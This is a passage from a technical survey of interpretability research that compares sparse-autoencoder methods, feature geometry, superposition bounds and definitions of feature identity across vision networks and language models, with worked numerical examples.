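*Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2 by Fel and colleagues, makes the most detailed case for a different geometry in vision. It reports latents that were active on every image, directions that crowded together, and pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Theories of superposition usually predict nearly perpendicular directions. However, opposite pairs are easy to reconcile with linear features, since a non-negative dictionary needs two latents for any property with two ends.

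Part of the crowding may come from the archetypal autoencoder rather than from DINOv2, because this kind of autoencoder tends to learn directions that crowd into few dimensions.

The results on position do not depend on the dictionary. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the remaining position information occupied only two dimensions, roughly a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Position is a continuous family, and it isn't sparse because every patch has one. But the family is flat, so two ordinary directions can describe it.

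The patches of a single image also form a smooth, low-dimensional cloud in which neighbouring parts of an object lie close together. This remained true after Fel and colleagues removed the information about position.

To explain these findings, they propose that an activation is a sum of a few mixtures of landmarks. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis and write it as

*x* = Σ *z*ᵢ*A*ᵢ

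Here *A*ᵢ contains one set of landmarks, such as those for animals, and *z*ᵢ contains the mixture weights, which add up to one. Two landmarks give a line segment, and three give a triangle.

Fel and colleagues offer three tests, none of which is very strong:

- Straight lines between two patches quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through a chain of similar patches stayed close to it. But these paths go from one real activation to the next, so they could hardly do otherwise.
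- Mixtures of only ten landmarks reconstructed an image's patches better than the sparse autoencoder did. But the landmarks were fitted to each image, while the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all images.
- The landmarks fell into groups that tended to be active together. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but other kinds of structure could produce such groups too.

Even if the hypothesis is right, one layer's activations aren't enough to recover the landmarks. For example, adding the same vector to every animal landmark and subtracting it from every colour landmark leaves all the sums unchanged. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the possibilities.

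### Matching pursuit, step by step

Hierarchies are another structure that standard encoders handle badly, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduces the matching-pursuit autoencoder to handle them. Its encoder chooses one latent at a time and subtracts that latent's contribution before choosing the next. At each step, it chooses the latent whose dictionary direction has the largest dot product with the remainder, and adds that dot product to the latent's activation.

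Suppose a dictionary has a direction for dogs, (1, 0, 0), and two for breeds, terrier at (0, 1, 0) and poodle at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The breeds overlap with each other but are at right angles to "dog". For a terrier with the activation vector (2, 1, 0), the encoder does this:

| Step | Dog | Terrier | Poodle | Latent chosen | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | Dog | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Terrier | (0, 0, 0) |

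After two steps nothing is left, so "poodle" stays off. A ReLU encoder that reads the same three directions all at once would turn "poodle" on at 0.6. A negative bias could prevent this, but if the terrier latent had the same bias, its activation would fall from 1 to 0.4.

Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on 20 artificial concepts arranged in two levels. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders merged some lower-level concepts with the ones above them, an instance of feature absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Matching pursuit recovered both the separate levels and the relations within them, as long as concepts on the same level did not overlap too much.

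Matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents on SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Extra matching pursuit steps at test time never increase the error, whereas changing *k* after training can make a TopK dictionary worse.

An encoder that works in several steps has an advantage on many kinds of data, so its better reconstruction doesn't show that these networks contain hierarchies. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder out of concern that a more powerful one might find features the network itself cannot read in a single layer, and that concern applies here too. Costa and colleagues see this as an advantage, since some real features may not be readable in one step. Deciding between these interpretations would require evidence of whether the network uses the extra features. Matching pursuit also still has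 to build rings from separate directions.

### Images and text compared

Colour is the clearest example of a continuous family that appears in both vision and language networks. In Llama 3.1 8B, colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running around a circle and lightness as another dimension. Goodfire cites several studies in which image models arrange colours by hue, saturation and lightness on similarly smooth surfaces. Llama learned its colour surface from text alone, so continuous families don't require continuous input.

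Hierarchies also occur in both, and some of the research that Fel and colleagues cite on their geometry comes from language models.

Michaud and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between a language model and a vision model. If a dictionary divides a continuous family of features very finely, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. In dictionaries for Gemma 2, few latents had a very close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to a neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours were dead. By contrast, a substantial share of the 7,680 latents in a dictionary for the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1 had a very close neighbour.

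This could mean that image networks have more continuous families, or at least that their dictionaries divide them more finely. But the Gemma dictionaries used JumpReLU and the InceptionV1 dictionary used an L1 penalty, which does little to prevent duplicate latents. The measure also misses coarser divisions. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring latents have a similarity of only 0.71, and even with 24 it is just below 0.97.

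Continuous families may well be more common in the early layers of image networks, since angle, size, position and brightness all vary continuously. Language has some continuous properties too, such as dates, quantities and degrees of certainty, but it also has many names and fixed phrases that don't form an obvious scale. However, nobody has measured what share of features belongs to a family in either kind of network. The existing evidence supports changing the autoencoder to handle continuous families wherever they occur, but it doesn't show that images need a different method from text.

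## What a common account of both kinds of network would have to state

A theory that covers both convolutional networks and language transformers would have to model the data and state the conditions under which one can recover its features. It would also have to explain how layers compute with features that share neurons, and define when two networks have the same feature. The mathematics of recovery is the most developed of these, although much of it assumes the feature directions are already known.

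### A model of the data

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) propose a model intended for both images and text. Each input has a long list of underlying variables, such as whether it contains an elephant, and only a few are active. Some unknown process turns these variables into a picture or a sentence, which the network turns into an activation vector. Both steps are nonlinear, but Klindt and colleagues assume that their combination is linear, so the activation vector is the usual weighted sum of feature directions.

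In one example, a vision transformer received pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The vectors for the two separate pictures added up to roughly the vector for the combined one.

They also rely on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about classifiers. If a network and its final linear layer reach the lowest possible loss on data with a certain cluster structure, the vector that feeds the final layer is a linear function of the variables. But the theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, which excludes superposition, and it does not cover the middle layers, where researchers train many dictionaries.

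Addition also loses information about which features belong to the same object. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same whether the triangle or the square is blue. A grid of image positions or a sequence of tokens can avoid this by keeping the two objects in separate vectors, but a single vector for a whole image cannot. A common account would therefore have to describe how features are divided between positions as well as how they add up at each one.

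### Recovery when the directions are known

Suppose we know the directions of all *n* features, and *k* of them are active in a layer with *m* dimensions. Under the compressed-sensing condition already used to compare networks, exact recovery of the feature values is possible when *m* is of order *k* ln(*n*/*k*). This requires suitable directions, but random ones usually are. With 100,000 features and 20 active, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) is 20 × ln 5,000, or about 170, so some constant multiple of 170 dimensions would be enough.

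To do this, a decoder has to search for the sparsest combination of features that explains the vector. A standard sparse autoencoder instead takes one dot product per latent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that reading every possible combination with one dot product per feature requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as *k*². Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't reduce this number much.

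The required *m* grows with the square of *k* because interference can add up. If any two directions overlap by at most μ, *k* active features can disturb a reading by up to *k*μ. To keep the error below ε, μ must be below ε/*k*, and random directions achieve this when *m* is about 4*k*² ln *n*/ε².

Usually, though, some of the interference cancels out. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features instead of the worst possible set. The required number of dimensions then grows only in proportion to *k*. The table applies these results to the example of 100,000 features with 20 active:

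| Decoder | Guarantee | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest combination | Exact for every combination | 170 times a constant |
| One dot product per feature | Error below 0.5 for one fixed combination, with 99% probability over random directions | 2,700 |
| One dot product per feature | Error below 0.5 for every combination | 74,000 |

The typical case leaves plenty of room for superposition, but the worst case would leave almost none, since 74,000 dimensions is close to one per feature.

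In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use a ReLU decoder to recover only which features are active. For evenly spread directions, they give an exact worst-case limit, which is 14 active features in 768 dimensions if there are about 40,000 features or more. For random sets of active features, their limit grows much faster, as *m*/ln *n* for *m* dimensions and *n* features. But with 49,152 features and a 10% chance of failure, the constants in their theorem for random sets guarantee only about two active features. Formulas for very large layers can therefore be a poor guide to layers of ordinary size.

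These conditions apply to any architecture, but networks may differ in whether they meet them. Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries for CLIP have 49,152 latents in 768 dimensions. If 500 latents were real features active on one patch, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) would be about 2,300, three times the number of dimensions. With 64 active, as in the TopK versions, it would be about 425, which is below 768. Even allowing for the missing constant, recovery clearly depends on how sparse images are, which is disputed.

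A common account would also have to state how the strengths of the active features are distributed. Vompa found that they fall off steeply in language models, which favours matching pursuit. In vision encoders the strengths are more even, and the choice of dictionary encoder makes less difference. Few other differences between vision and language networks bear directly on the choice of method.

### Learning the directions as well

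A dictionary for a real network has to learn the feature directions from the same activations it decodes. Klindt and colleagues point out that the compressed-sensing condition assumes these directions are already known.

Cui and colleagues analysed a simplified autoencoder without biases or a sparsity penalty and found that it generally fails to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, the three arrows in two dimensions represent features of strength 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The best autoencoder by their analysis returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

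Part of this loss is unavoidable. Because the three arrows add up to zero, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation vector as the original strengths, so no decoder can detect that the weakest feature was on. The encoder causes the rest of the loss, since a sparse search could have returned 0.4 and 0.2, keeping two features instead of one.

They also proved that their autoencoder has a unique, correct solution in the limit where features are so rare that almost no input contains two. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2*m* directions in *m* dimensions can meet this condition, so the theorem covers at most twice as many features as dimensions. Dictionaries for real networks often have many times more latents than that.

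Shi and colleagues mention a recovery guarantee for another kind of autoencoder, which relies on its own model of the activations. They stress that finding a recognisable label for a latent does not show that the network meets the assumptions of such a theorem. Continuous families of features, such as curve angles, are an obvious way to violate those assumptions.

### Computing with features that share neurons

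A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a layer must be able to rearrange a million features into any order, with the weights determining which order. There are 1,000,000! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, so a layer with a square weight matrix needs at least about 1,500 neurons. By contrast, the number of dimensions needed to store sparse features grows only with the logarithm of their number.

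They show that, in general, computing *n*′ new features takes at least on the order of √(*n*′ ln *n*′) neurons in networks of fixed depth and precision. The underlying limit on the number of bits holds for any architecture, but it applies to a layer that must be able to compute every function in a large family. A single function may need far fewer weights. Their matching construction, which computes the AND of chosen pairs of features, uses only ordinary feed-forward layers and assumes that very few features are active at once.

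Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found a simple way for neurons to share this work. Each neuron adds up a random selection of on-off features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it fires only if at least two of its features are on. To compute "fur AND boundary", the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both:

- If fur and boundary are on and everything else is off, all these neurons output 1, so the average is 1.
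- If only fur is on, they all output 0.
- If fur and sky are on, only the neurons that also happen to be connected to sky output 1. If each feature connects to 5% of neurons, the average is about 0.05.

The same neurons can serve many other pairs, as long as few features are on at once. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can make every pairwise AND readable in this way, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. But some of their bounds are useful only for enormous networks. For a million input features that each have their own neuron, one bound contains a factor of about 25 billion.

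Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give more practical numbers for a related problem, which is how wide a stored vector must be for a separate threshold neuron to read each pairwise AND from it. For 100,000 features with 20 active, their formulas give about 2,900 to 4,600 dimensions, depending on the bias and on how one counts errors. This is not much more than the 2,700 needed to read single features by dot product. But the formulas assume random directions and random sets of active features.

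None of this shows that training finds such solutions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half the inputs and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it appeared to compute all 100 functions, using a different small set of neurons for each input.

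The fourth-power loss favours sharing because it penalises one large error more than several moderate ones. An error of 1 on one input gives a loss of 1 under both the squared and fourth-power losses. Errors of 0.8 on two inputs give a total of 1.28 under the squared loss but only 0.82 under the fourth-power loss. Image classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't show which solution they would learn.

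*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that large language models correct errors in individual features. Such correction would help a network compute through many layers without interference building up. Reading an AND from a layer with a probe is weaker evidence, because Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random layers also make such ANDs readable.

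### What shared weights and attention add

These results don't deal specifically with weight sharing across image positions, but the counting argument implies that extra positions do not let a convolutional layer compute more kinds of feature. Sharing saves weights by computing the same features at every position. For example, a 3×3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels has about 2.4 million weights and produces about 100,000 activations on a 14-by-14 grid. A fully connected layer between two such grids would need about 10 billion weights.

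Convolutional layers and transformers' feed-forward layers both reuse the same weights at every position, but a convolutional filter combines several positions at once. If 20 features of strength 1 are active in random directions in 512 dimensions, they add an error of about √(20/512), or 0.2, to the reading of another feature. A filter that detects fur anywhere in a 3×3 area adds up nine such readings. If their errors are independent, the total error is about 0.6, while fur at a single position still contributes only 1. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar content, so a theory of convolutional networks would need to include correlations between positions.

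Attention also combines positions, but the mixture depends on the input. If a head averages ten tokens equally, and each token has 20 active features that the others don't share, the result contains 200 features at a tenth of their original strength. For 100,000 possible features, *k* ln(*n*/*k*) rises from about 170 to 1,240. A head that attends to one token avoids this increase. A theory of transformers would therefore need to account for how attention spreads over tokens as well as how sparse each token is.

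Attention also computes on superposed features. A head compares a query from one token with a key from another, so its score can depend on one feature in the first token and a different feature in the second. If each token has 20 active features, the score includes 400 pairs, and all the unintended pairs can interfere. The bound on weights covers attention, but the AND constructions above don't show how to arrange a head's queries and keys.

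Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode sparse features in several steps. If trained transformers do this, they may use features packed too tightly for a standard sparse autoencoder to recover.

### When two latents are the same feature

We could call two latents the same feature if they fire on the same inputs, point in the same direction, have the same effect on the output, or are built by the weights from the same earlier features. These definitions can conflict even within one network.

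Direction is ambiguous because a feature can have two. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction in which a layer writes a feature from the direction used to read it. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (3, 1). It can read "cat" with (1, −3) and "happy" with (0, 1):

| Reading direction | Response to "cat" | Response to "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat": (1, −3) | 1 | 0 |
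| "happy": (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both readings are perfect, even though the two writing directions are only 18 degrees apart and the directions for writing and reading "cat" are 72 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues proved that much more extreme cases can occur with many features. But if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, each feature's reading and writing directions must nearly agree.

A latent's encoder and decoder can differ in the same way. Two latents with the same encoder weights fire on the same inputs, but they have different effects if their decoder directions differ. Latents that share a decoder direction can have the same effect even if their encoder weights differ and they fire on different inputs. This is a good reason to compare both encoders and decoders, as Paulo and Belrose did.

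Shi and colleagues report cases of such disagreement. In tests on artificial data by Bal, some latents pointed in a feature's direction but did not fire when the feature was present. In another study, researchers took groups of language-model latents that fired on similar text and asked a second model to pick the one with a given causal effect. The text that made a latent fire was a poor guide to its effect. Given examples of that text, the second model scored 0.457, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Adding information about how each latent connects to later ones improved the score to 0.381.

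Two latents can also fire on the same inputs even though the network builds them from different features. If every dog in a set of photographs stands on a lawn, a latent built from snouts and fur may fire on the same pictures as one built from grass. A picture of a dog indoors would distinguish them, because only the first should fire.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare latents with the surrounding weights instead of collecting example texts. They multiply a latent's encoder weights by the language model's word embeddings to see which tokens would switch it on. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the output weights to see which tokens it promotes, and by the next layer's query and key weights to see how it could affect attention.

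They then tested the predictions about output by switching latents off. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, switching off a latent whose top output tokens formed a coherent group changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparable latents without such a group, the median change was only 0.02 to 0.13. The weights therefore predict some real effects, at least for latents tied to particular words.

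A network's design also affects the results. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read input tokens and score output tokens. By either measure, latents tied to recognisable words are most common in its early and late layers. Llama 3.1 uses separate matrices, and its early latents mostly respond to input words while its late ones mostly predict output words. If one design choice can make two language models differ this much, a difference between a language model and an image network need not be due to the difference between text and images.

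An image network has no word embeddings, so the input side of this method would have to start from pixels or early filters. The output side is easier to adapt, because an image classifier scores named classes. One could test whether a latent in InceptionV1 raises the score for a dog breed and a latent in a language model raises the score for the breed's name. This might work for latents near the output, but two latents could pass the test even if one recognises fur and the other recognises a sentence about pedigrees. A curve detector or a latent for verb endings is too far from the output to be identified by its effect there, so a useful definition would have to include how the network builds the feature.
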